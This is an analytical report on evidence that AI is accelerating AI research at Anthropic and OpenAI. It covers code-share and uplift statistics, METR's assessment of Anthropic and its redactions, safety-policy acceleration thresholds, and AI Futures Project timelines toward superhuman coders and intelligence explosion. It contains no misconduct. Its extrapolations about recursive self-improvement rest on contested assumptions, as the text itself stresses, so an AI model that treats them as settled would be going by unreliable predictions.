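| Anthropic | Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development | August 2026 | Work, as rated by Anthropic's own models |
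| OpenAI | 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday | August 2026 | Running time |
| OpenAI | AI cuts a small model's training time by 43% | November 2026 | One test task |
| Anthropic | Median uplift of 2 among heavy users | November 2025 | Staff's own estimates |
| Anthropic | Progress at 1.5 to 1.7 times its earlier rate | Autumn 2026 | Growth of benchmark scores |

Only the estimates based on benchmark scores measure progress itself. A forecaster has to add assumptions to get a rate of progress from any of the other figures, and the result depends heavily on those assumptions.

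### Shares and quantities of code

The AI share of code is the fraction of new code that AI writes, which does not measure how much more a team produces. If people go on writing as much by hand as before, a share of 50% means that total code has doubled, and a share of 80% means that it has grown fivefold. If AI only writes lines that people would otherwise have typed, total code has not grown, and the gain is whatever time they save. A share also becomes less informative as it nears 100%. If the amount people write by hand stays constant, a rise from 90% to 99% means a tenfold increase in total code.

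Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that each engineer merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. This is consistent with AI writing over 80% of the code. If people write no more by hand than they used to, AI must be writing at least 87.5% of the lines. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because counting lines measures quantity, not quality. It also says that it does not reward staff for writing more lines, which removes one motive for padding.

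Kwa (2026), the METR researcher who led the original work on time horizons, estimated the uplift implied by eight times as much code. He assumed that each line is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and every standard economic model he tried then gave an uplift above 2 from coding agents alone. He warns that others at METR disagree and that only Claude has checked his mathematics.

The argument depends on how far code can substitute for other work. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and research needs code and other work in a fixed ratio. If coding then took no time, the researcher could spend the whole day on other work, which would at most double both that work and research output. A commenter on Kwa's note points out that the amount of code would also at most double, unless some of it was wasted. Anthropic observes eight times as much code. So either the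 extra code partly replaces other work, for instance when a researcher tests an idea instead of thinking it through, or much of it is worth little.

In a simple model of the first possibility, with code and other work each given half the weight, uplift is the square root of the growth in useful code:

| Value of a new line compared with an old one | Growth in useful code | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 8-fold | 2.8 |
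| Half | 4-fold | 2.0 |
| A quarter | 2-fold | 1.4 |

Another commenter describes testing more product ideas in code but finding good ones only about as often as before. That would make a new line of code worth much less than an old one. Anthropic's own doubts support the same conclusion, so the eightfold figure is compatible with an uplift well under 2.

### The work that Claude "leads"

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates AI's role in the company's AI R&D work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously (Business Today, *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*). At AL4, or "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt with a person overseeing it. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. By August it was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any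 area that Anthropic measured.

The jump from 1% to 26% probably exaggerates how much Claude's contribution grew, because the index counts a task only once Claude does most of it. Suppose that Claude does 70% of the work on each of 100 similar tasks in February and 85% in August, and that a rater takes "most of a task" to mean at least 80%. The share of tasks that Claude leads then rises from 0% to 100%, although its share of the work grew by only 15 percentage points.

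The raters were Anthropic's own models, and Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI work. Ratings that are always a little too high would inflate the level but might leave the trend roughly right, while a change in the rating standard between two measurements would distort the trend as well. People could grade a sample of the same tasks without knowing the models' ratings, and publishing the comparison would help show how large the problem is.

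Extrapolating the index is tempting. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's projection that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could come close to full automation by the end of that year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) But the two published values, taken as 1% in February and 26% in August, support very different dates:

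| How the share grows | Claude leads 50% | Claude leads 90% |
|---|---|---|
| By the same number of points each month | February 2027 | Late 2027 |
| Along an S-shaped curve | October 2026 | Early 2027 |

Neither date is a forecast for AGI, or even for automated AI research, because the last tenth of the work may be the hardest. The index also does not measure how much time Claude saves. If the 26% of work that Claude leads had taken 26% of staff time and now took none, output would rise by a factor of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. Any time saved on work in which Claude collaborates would add to that.

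### What OpenAI and Google disclose

OpenAI measures how much its agents run. According to *2027*, a blog post by therandomarchivist on the pace of AI research, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by August 2026. If an agent-workday is eight hours, that is about one agent running day and night for each employee. The ratio doesn't show how much the agents produce. If an agent-workday produced as much as a human workday, total output would be 4.1 times what people produce alone. If it produced a tenth as much, total output would be about 1.3 times as high. Running time also increases when agents repeat a failed attempt all night, which adds nothing to the research.

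OpenAI's success rates on real research tasks are more useful because they measure results. Naam points out that Anthropic has not published comparably detailed data. Readers can therefore compare OpenAI's agents with METR's time horizons, but they must take Anthropic's description of the work Claude leads largely on trust.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, published on 17 November 2026, includes a direct test of whether AI can improve the training of AI. According to therandomarchivist, Astra rewrote the training process of a small language model and cut training time by an average of 42.87%. Sol cut it by 14.59% on comparable tasks. Astra's version was therefore about 1.75 times as fast as the baseline, and Sol's was about 1.17 times as fast.

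These experiments were short and ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip. A model can also save more when the baseline is wasteful, and a frontier laboratory has already spent years removing waste from its own training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the past gain in efficiency came from changes whose value grows with scale, which a short run on one chip would hardly show. The test is evidence that Astra is a much stronger research engineer than Sol, but it is weaker evidence that Astra makes OpenAI's research 1.75 times as fast.

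OpenAI nevertheless rated Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, making it the first model the company had released at that level. The April 2025 edition of its safety framework defined the level as a model as useful to each researcher as a very good mid-career engineer working as an assistant, but gave no figure for the uplift.

Google has given even less quantitative information. Its co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". Two weeks later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already speeding up training and releases and that he expected more of this within a year. Neither Brin nor Pichai said how large the effect was.

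### What staff believe and what a trial measured

The simplest way to measure uplift is to ask people how much faster they work with AI. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic reported a median speed-up factor of 2 and a mean above 3 among staff who used the model heavily. A mean so far above the median usually comes from a few very high answers. Heavy users are the people who have found AI most helpful, so their answers are a poor guide to the speed-up across the whole company.

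METR had already found that such answers can be badly wrong. In early 2025 it ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI, usually the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

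So a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, while the developer thought it had taken about 80. The developer overestimated the speed-up by a factor of 1.5. Anthropic's heavy users reported a median uplift of 2, which would fall to 1.3 if they overestimated by the same factor.

There is no good reason to expect exactly the same error at Anthropic, however. Many of the developers in METR's trial were using Cursor for the first time, and most had little practice with such tools. One of the most experienced developers was 38% faster with AI. Anthropic's staff have months of experience with much better models, and they can share what works. They may also overrate their own company's product. Although the trial is strong evidence that people judge their own speed poorly, it is weak evidence about how much AI helps a laboratory in late 2026.

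METR tried to update the result with newer models. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says that the new data suggest a material speed-up, but that the method has become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to risk having to do it by hand. For example, if a hypothetical developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't affect the rest, AI saves 25% of the total time. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the study finds a saving of only 14%.

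Many developers now also run several agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. Suppose three tasks would each take a developer 90 minutes by hand, and agents working in parallel finish all three in three hours. Each task appears to take twice as long with AI, but the developer saves an hour and a half overall. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it appeared in its raw data, and is looking at other ways to measure it, such as analysing records of what coding agents do.

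### METR's review of the February risk report

Anthropic used staff answers in its February 2026 risk report, where it argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed the report in May and concluded that it did not adequately support this claim. According to METR, the survey of how staff used the model offered little evidence about the level of risk, because it covered too few people, allowed only coarse answers and had poorly framed questions. METR also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

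Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which would hardly matter in a large survey but can in a small one. If a company asked 15 people whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and 14 said no and one did not answer, reporting 15 noes would imply that everyone agreed when one person's view was unknown. Even the 14 real answers would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 19% of all staff thinking that the model could do the job.

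METR's most important objection for forecasting was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A model that tripled everyone's output but could not replace a single researcher would count as harmless under a test for full automation, even though it could bring about AGI much sooner.

METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion. It judged the risk to be very low because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because there was no public report of the model automating a key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on an earlier review, for which Anthropic had supplied non-public material: answers to more than two dozen questions, a draft internal review and five passages missing from the public version of a report. METR recommended larger surveys with finer answer options, and indicators that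 would give earlier warning.

### Why uplift is not acceleration

Even a perfectly measured uplift does not tell a forecaster how much faster models improve. Two calculations lie between them. The first covers the work that AI does not speed up:

uplift = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

Here s is the share of the original working time spent on tasks that AI makes k times faster. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster. Work that took 100 hours now takes 28, with 20 hours for the part AI doesn't speed up and 8 for the rest, so output rises by a factor of about 3.6. Someone who works only on the 80% would truthfully report an uplift of 10.

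The second calculation covers compute, since more work by staff does not produce more chips for experiments. A common way to represent this is

acceleration = upliftᵃ

where a is between 0 and 1 and is smaller the more compute limits progress. Assume that progress grows with the square root of labour, so that a is 0.5. The 3.6-fold rise in output then makes progress about 1.9 times as fast. All these inputs are assumptions, and the next table varies two of them. Its last column uses the weight of 0.67 that Whitfill and colleagues gave to research labour.

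| Share of work that AI makes ten times faster | Uplift | Acceleration, a = 0.33 | Acceleration, a = 0.5 | Acceleration, a = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.6 |

Making AI faster at its current work has a limited effect. If AI took no time to do the 80% of the work it already does, uplift would be 5 and acceleration would be only 2.2, with a = 0.5. Extending AI to more of the work matters more, which is a reason to watch Anthropic's automation index despite its faults.

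Confusing uplift with acceleration can change a forecast substantially. Suppose AGI is 42 index points away and models gain 14 points a year, so it would arrive in three years. If progress becomes 1.9 times as fast, AGI arrives in 19 months. A forecaster who uses the uplift of 3.6 instead of the acceleration gets 10 months.

Uplift is also measured against work without AI, while acceleration is measured against an earlier rate of progress. A laboratory that doubled its staff and used no AI would have an uplift of 1, but if *a* is 0.5, it would progress 1.4 times as fast as before. Anthropic's informal staff polls in October averaged a 12-fold uplift, while METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put acceleration at about 1.9. Because the baselines differ, these figures could both be correct.

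### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic estimates acceleration by comparing how fast its models' scores rise now with how fast they rose before, using the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Mowshowitz, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the current rate was at least 1.5 times the earlier one, and the card for a smaller Haiku model reported about 1.7 times. These estimates don't require an assumption about how staff time turns into progress.

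But they can mistake a single jump for lasting acceleration. Suppose a laboratory's models gain 10 points a year, one new model adds an extra 6 points, and growth then continues as before. Half a year after the start of the comparison, the models have gained 11 points, and the laboratory appears to be improving at 2.2 times its old rate. The ratio falls to 1.6 after a full year and 1.3 after two, whereas with lasting acceleration it would not fall.

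Claude Mythos Preview may have been such a jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the model was unusually large for Anthropic, in which case growth could slow once compute returns to its trend. Anthropic may also tune its models more closely to its internal benchmarks, which would raise the AECI above what Epoch AI would measure. In an assessment of one new Claude model, Anthropic attributed the faster progress to specific advances that human researchers made without meaningful help from the models available at the time. So a ratio of 1.5 or 1.7 does not by itself show that AI caused the speed-up.

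The cause of faster progress matters under Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold in the July 2026 version. Anthropic reaches it when two conditions are met. The first is that capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, or that the company expects them to. The second is that AI, rather than extra compute or other inputs, could plausibly be the reason.

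Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, covered the models the company had on 15 July. Citing it, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. This describes uplift, while the threshold concerns acceleration. The press could easily confuse the two because both involve a factor of two.

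METR read a private version of the same report, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the wording:

| | Public version | Private version |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the speed-up | "not yet by a factor of 2" | A central estimate just below 2 |
| Uncertainty | – | More likely too high than too low, but "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |

According to Brinsa, METR used the private figures to calculate the acceleration behind one leading indicator and got 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

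The public wording was compatible with Anthropic's best estimate, but it hid how close that estimate was to 2. Suppose the central estimate was 1.95, with a standard error of 0.3. There would then be a 43% chance that the true value was above 2, or somewhat less if the estimate was more likely too high. A reader of the public version might have guessed 1.5. In the example with 42 points to go, AGI is two years away at 1.5 and 18 months away at 1.95.

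In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed on 5 November that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold by then. Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it.

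A company has a reason to report that it is just short of a threshold it set for itself, and to tell investors that its research is getting faster. But Anthropic disclosed a good deal that it could have withheld. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expected little from these documents but found that this one, at 186 pages, contained alarming details that Anthropic was not obliged to publish. Anthropic also gave METR the private version that exposed the difference in wording. Cautious drafting explains that difference better than an attempt to deceive does, but readers of the next such statement should ask for the estimate and its range, not only whether it is above or below 2.

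Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its scaling policy, wrote on 5 November that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that he promised Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks. Amodei wrote in an essay published on 30 November that AI could not yet build its own successor but might soon be able to. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the essay includes a new rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable.

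The rule could provide the comparison that staff surveys lack. Anthropic could measure how much its capability researchers get done in those two weeks and in the two weeks after, when they have the new model. The result would understate total uplift, because researchers would still have the previous model during the wait and would need time to learn the new one. They might also put off work until the new model arrived, which would exaggerate the difference. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides which work is exempt as safety research. Outsiders would need to know how Anthropic classified the work before they could trust the comparison.

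## METR's assessment of acceleration inside Anthropic

Until autumn 2026, outsiders mostly had to rely on figures Anthropic chose to publish to judge how much AI was speeding up its research. METR then spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. In its report of 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

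METR had not expected this acceleration. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening, METR reasoned that research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so a marked acceleration would probably need a large increase in some other input. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

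### What METR saw and found

Four METR researchers worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and headcount, measures of algorithmic efficiency, and records of spending on AI agents. The METR researchers interviewed about 15 key staff on agreed topics, which excluded the most sensitive ones. They also worked closely with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration. Anthropic refused a few of METR's data requests.

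In exchange, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted material.

| Question | METR's answer | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How fast has the AECI grown since October 2025, relative to before? | 1.9 times | 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
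| How fast is Anthropic improving its models on well-specified tasks, relative to before? | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| How much of the present acceleration is due to AI? | About 80% | Very uncertain |
| Will a bottleneck stop further progress within 12 months? | No evidence of one | METR is not confident |

The first answer comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company made as much progress in one year as it would have made in about two at its old rate. The second is METR's judgement from everything it saw, about which its staff disagreed. It is almost the same as the benchmark result, with a somewhat wider range. The redacted evidence therefore probably mattered less for estimating the size of the acceleration than for judging its cause and how likely it was to continue.

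### What moves a ratio of slopes

The 1.9 is the slope of the AECI since October 2025 divided by its slope before then. Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that METR's estimate varies by more than its 95% interval when the method changes. Such an interval usually covers the scatter of scores around the fitted lines, but not the analyst's choice of lines.

The measured acceleration depends partly on the date chosen for the break. Suppose a laboratory gained 12 points a year from March 2024 to October 2025 and 24 a year afterwards. Putting the break three months too early or too late would make the acceleration look smaller, with a ratio of about 1.8 instead of 2. But if growth never changed and the scores are noisy, searching for the most striking break can make chance variation look like acceleration. October 2025 is at least a plausible date, because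 Claude Opus 4.5, which persuaded many programmers that AI agents worked, came out the following month.

A break can also be a single jump, as Claude Mythos Preview may have been. After a single jump, the ratio falls over the following months. The most recent models therefore matter most, and Anthropic had not released them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October.

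Adding unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9. Mowshowitz argues that the public scores could still fit a single jump at Mythos, but that the internal scores cannot. The internal scores are the right data for the question, though outsiders cannot test the unreleased models. Inconsistent dating can also distort the estimate. Suppose scores grow by a steady 12 points a year, and an analyst dates older models by their release, three months after training, but newer ones by the end of training. A continuous line through both groups gains 15 points in the year after the switch, so the analyst wrongly finds an acceleration of 1.25.

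The ratio depends on the baseline as much as on the recent scores, and METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company gained 12 points a year then and 22.8 now, the ratio is 1.9. If it could have sustained 15 points a year without AI, the speedup due to AI is only 1.5. But Anthropic's staff were already using AI in 2025, so the baseline may include some of AI's help, which would make the ratio too low.

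Including every developer's public models would also give a lower figure. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose about 15 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and about 16 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which is hardly any acceleration. A single laboratory can speed up by catching up with rivals while the field keeps its pace. The public scores also leave out the internal models that raised Anthropic's figure, so they cannot refute METR's result for Anthropic.

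### Compute and other causes

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It had Anthropic's compute figures, and a rough calculation suggests that such growth would have been obvious. In Ho and colleagues' data, the best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year. Algorithms supplied 0.297 of that, which leaves about 0.25 for compute. By their estimate of how much capability extra compute adds, this corresponds to compute growing about 4.5-fold a year. For compute alone to make the total yearly gain 1.9 times as large, it would have had to grow about 86-fold a year.

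This does not rule out that Anthropic used the same compute better, for instance by moving more of it to reinforcement learning, which might raise scores quickly for a while and then stop helping. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for a factor of about 1.7, and without AI Anthropic would be progressing only 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast as before. Kwa's disputed estimate that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output would be compatible with these figures, since progress rises more slowly than output.

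The 80% figure is much less certain than the finding about compute, because METR did not observe Anthropic working without AI. It had to judge from interviews, internal surveys and documents how much of the remaining acceleration to credit to AI. METR says the interviews and surveys are consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, but they could also be consistent with a smaller effect. If, hypothetically, the research staff had doubled over the same period and progress grew as the square root of labour, the new people would account for a factor of 1.4. That would leave a factor of about 1.36 for everything else, so AI could account for at most half of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale. METR had headcount figures and could allow for staff growth, but outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

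Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant. In METR's view, it cannot yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Scripps News reports that researchers described "signs of life" suggesting this could change soon. If it did, AI would take over tasks that now have to wait for people, and the acceleration could increase even if AI did its present work no faster.

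### The twelve-fold polls

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains do not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

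The average may be far from what most people answered. If nine people answer 4 and one answers 84, the mean is 12, although nobody gave an answer near it. People also tend to report speed rather than value. In METR's (2026) survey of AI use, participants' median estimate was a 3-fold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work.

In the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already questioned a smaller figure, a fourfold uplift. Taken literally, that uplift would make AI as valuable to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The author considered this very unlikely.

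OpenAI used a better question when, according to iXBT, it asked 101 of its researchers what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff. A team that does as much with 60 people and AI as with 100 people and no AI has an uplift of about 1.7. Someone with a real uplift of 12 should be willing to give up 92% of the team. The two companies use different models, and people may be reluctant to trade away their colleagues, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the wording of the question strongly affects the answer.

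Still, the 12-fold uplift doesn't strictly contradict METR's result. If acceleration is uplift raised to the power of 0.5, progress is 3.5 times as fast, which is above METR's range. With a power of 0.33, for research that depends more on compute, progress is 2.3 times as fast, which is within the range. Since almost any plausible acceleration can be reconciled with some poll result in this way, METR was right to give the polls little weight.

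### Bottlenecks over the next twelve months

METR found no evidence that algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would significantly hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. It therefore sees a significant risk that better models will speed up research further. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it says it is not confident in its current view.

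Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so outsiders can't judge how close METR came to finding a bottleneck. METR changed its mind several times in eleven weeks and might well do so again with another month of access. The finding also covers only a year. OpenAI's spending plans imply that its compute growth will slow from about 2028, and a laboratory with no shortage in 2027 could still face one then.

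Even without a bottleneck, acceleration would not necessarily lead to further acceleration, because that depends on the returns to research effort. METR's result shows a higher rate of progress over one year, but nobody can reliably predict from it how that rate will change.

### The redactions and what outsiders can check

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions on the day the report came out. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. But he said details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though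 it was still weighing the arguments.

Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of runaway AI progress who wrote that the report "is missing too much". Cotra finds the report's conclusions alarming but also wants far more concrete evidence. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if METR could not have got access without them. He thinks Congress should read the full version and supports a suggestion to subpoena Anthropic for it.

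McCandlish's argument is convincing for descriptions of training methods, which a rival could copy, but weaker for aggregate figures. A rival would learn little about how to train a model from the growth in Anthropic's research staff or from the slope ratio calculated with several break dates, yet readers could use both to test METR's conclusions. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Anthropic could let a second evaluator read the full report in confidence, which would check that judgement without publishing details that rivals could use.

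Trust in that judgement depends partly on METR's independence. It takes no money from AI companies, though they give it access to their models, and none of its staff held shares in Anthropic at the time. But it needs the companies' cooperation, and some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work there. One of the report's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR now requires anyone in that position to withdraw from the work.

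These ties give METR a reason to avoid conclusions that Anthropic would dislike. It is hard to say whether Anthropic disliked this one, because faster progress appeals to investors but brings the company closer to a threshold in its own safety policy. But METR also said that Anthropic's public August risk report understated the acceleration at the time, which an evaluator trying to please the company would probably have left out.

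On 10 November, Anthropic went further than its August report and told investors that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic stated, with uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the announcement is about where the company's research is heading. The announcement adds some support for METR's conclusion, but little of it is independent, because Anthropic and METR were working from largely the same internal data.

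Later assessments may be easier to check. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over what evaluators working inside the companies could publish. Ten days later, Anthropic announced less restrictive terms for a separate arrangement with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can demand only narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute them in public without revealing what they cover. Model architecture remains off limits, which could prevent METR from tracing an advance to its cause.

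### Clean tasks and one laboratory

The AECI consists of tasks that a program or a language model can grade. METR's estimate therefore covers well-specified work, and METR is less sure how far the acceleration extends to messier tasks. This matters for AGI because most jobs include work with vague goals and no set answer to grade against. If progress on such work has not sped up, a forecaster who applies the factor of two to all the remaining progress needed for AGI will predict too early a date. METR also warns of the opposite error, since growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in models' real-world abilities.

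Data from OpenAI suggest a smaller acceleration. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, includes the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. iXBT reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on this version since August 2025, while Epoch AI measured 14 points a year for the period since late 2024. The ratio of about 1.2 may slightly understate the change, because Epoch AI's period includes much of OpenAI's, but it is still below the lower bound of METR's 95% interval for Anthropic.

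OpenAI researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although AI helped carry them out. Some staff who worked on pre-training said they had developed solutions with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas.

The two laboratories' results may differ because Anthropic uses AI better, because it started from a slower baseline, or because the two indexes include different benchmarks and models. Outsiders can't tell which of these explanations are right until the companies publish comparable scores with dates. A forecaster can reasonably use a factor of about two for Anthropic's recent progress on well-specified tasks. For the industry, a factor between 1 and 1.5 fits the public scores and OpenAI's figure better.

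## The AI Futures Project's forecasts, 2025 to 2026

Several forecasters moved their dates because METR found that Anthropic now progresses about twice as fast as it used to. The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, moved its dates by years. The team has used rates of progress to forecast dates since April 2025, and has published its methods and most of its corrections. The table gives the medians of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland.

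| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | "Intelligence explosion" (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

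In August, Kokotajlo still gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. That milestone is harder than an automated coder, so the November revision is larger than it looks.

### AI 2027 and its curve

In the scenario *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. Kokotajlo considered 2027 the single most likely year, though it was not his median. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome.

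The scenario puts the best Chinese models about six months behind OpenBrain's in mid-2026. In August 2026, the team thought this was about right. The Epoch Capabilities Index showed a gap of about four months, but if the gap were that short, a Chinese model should already have matched Claude Mythos Preview, and the team didn't think one had. The team had also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by then, but found no sign of this.

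The dates came from a separate document, *Timelines Forecast*, in which Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predicted when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder". A company meets this definition if it can use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each coding 30 times as fast as its best engineer. Their first method extrapolates METR's time horizon to estimate when it will be long enough for a superhuman coder. The extrapolation starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic's median estimate of the required horizon was 1.5 months of work, while Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years.

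Lifland gave a 45% chance that doublings would get faster even without help from AI, and Jurkovic gave 40%. In that case each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The next table applies both curves from March 2025, leaving out the smaller adjustments for cost, speed and unreleased models.

| Horizon required | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
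|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | November 2033 | August 2028 |

The main criticism of the forecast is that the faster curve largely fixes a date before 2029, regardless of what AI can do now. Its doublings add up to 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, and any horizon the forecaster requires is reached before then. The starting point hardly matters either. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon had been 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes, the ten-year horizon would arrive only four months later.

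The team argues in defence that a machine able to do tasks of any length has an infinite horizon, so the trend must eventually bend upwards. That is a good reason to expect a bend at some point, but it doesn't show that the bend began in March 2025 or that each doubling takes 10% less time.

So far, though, the horizon itself has grown faster than forecast. By March 2026 the steady curve would have reached about 95 minutes and the faster one just under two hours. Naam puts Mythos Preview, which METR tested that month, at four hours. METR's change of task set may explain part of the difference.

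Lifland and Jurkovic's second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks on which they expected AI to match the best people, probably in 2026. They then estimated how long AI would take to close seven remaining gaps, such as working in large codebases or without ready-made tests. Lifland's medians for the gaps add up to about 42 months at the 2024 rate of progress. The total is shorter in the simulation because AI speeds up research along the way.

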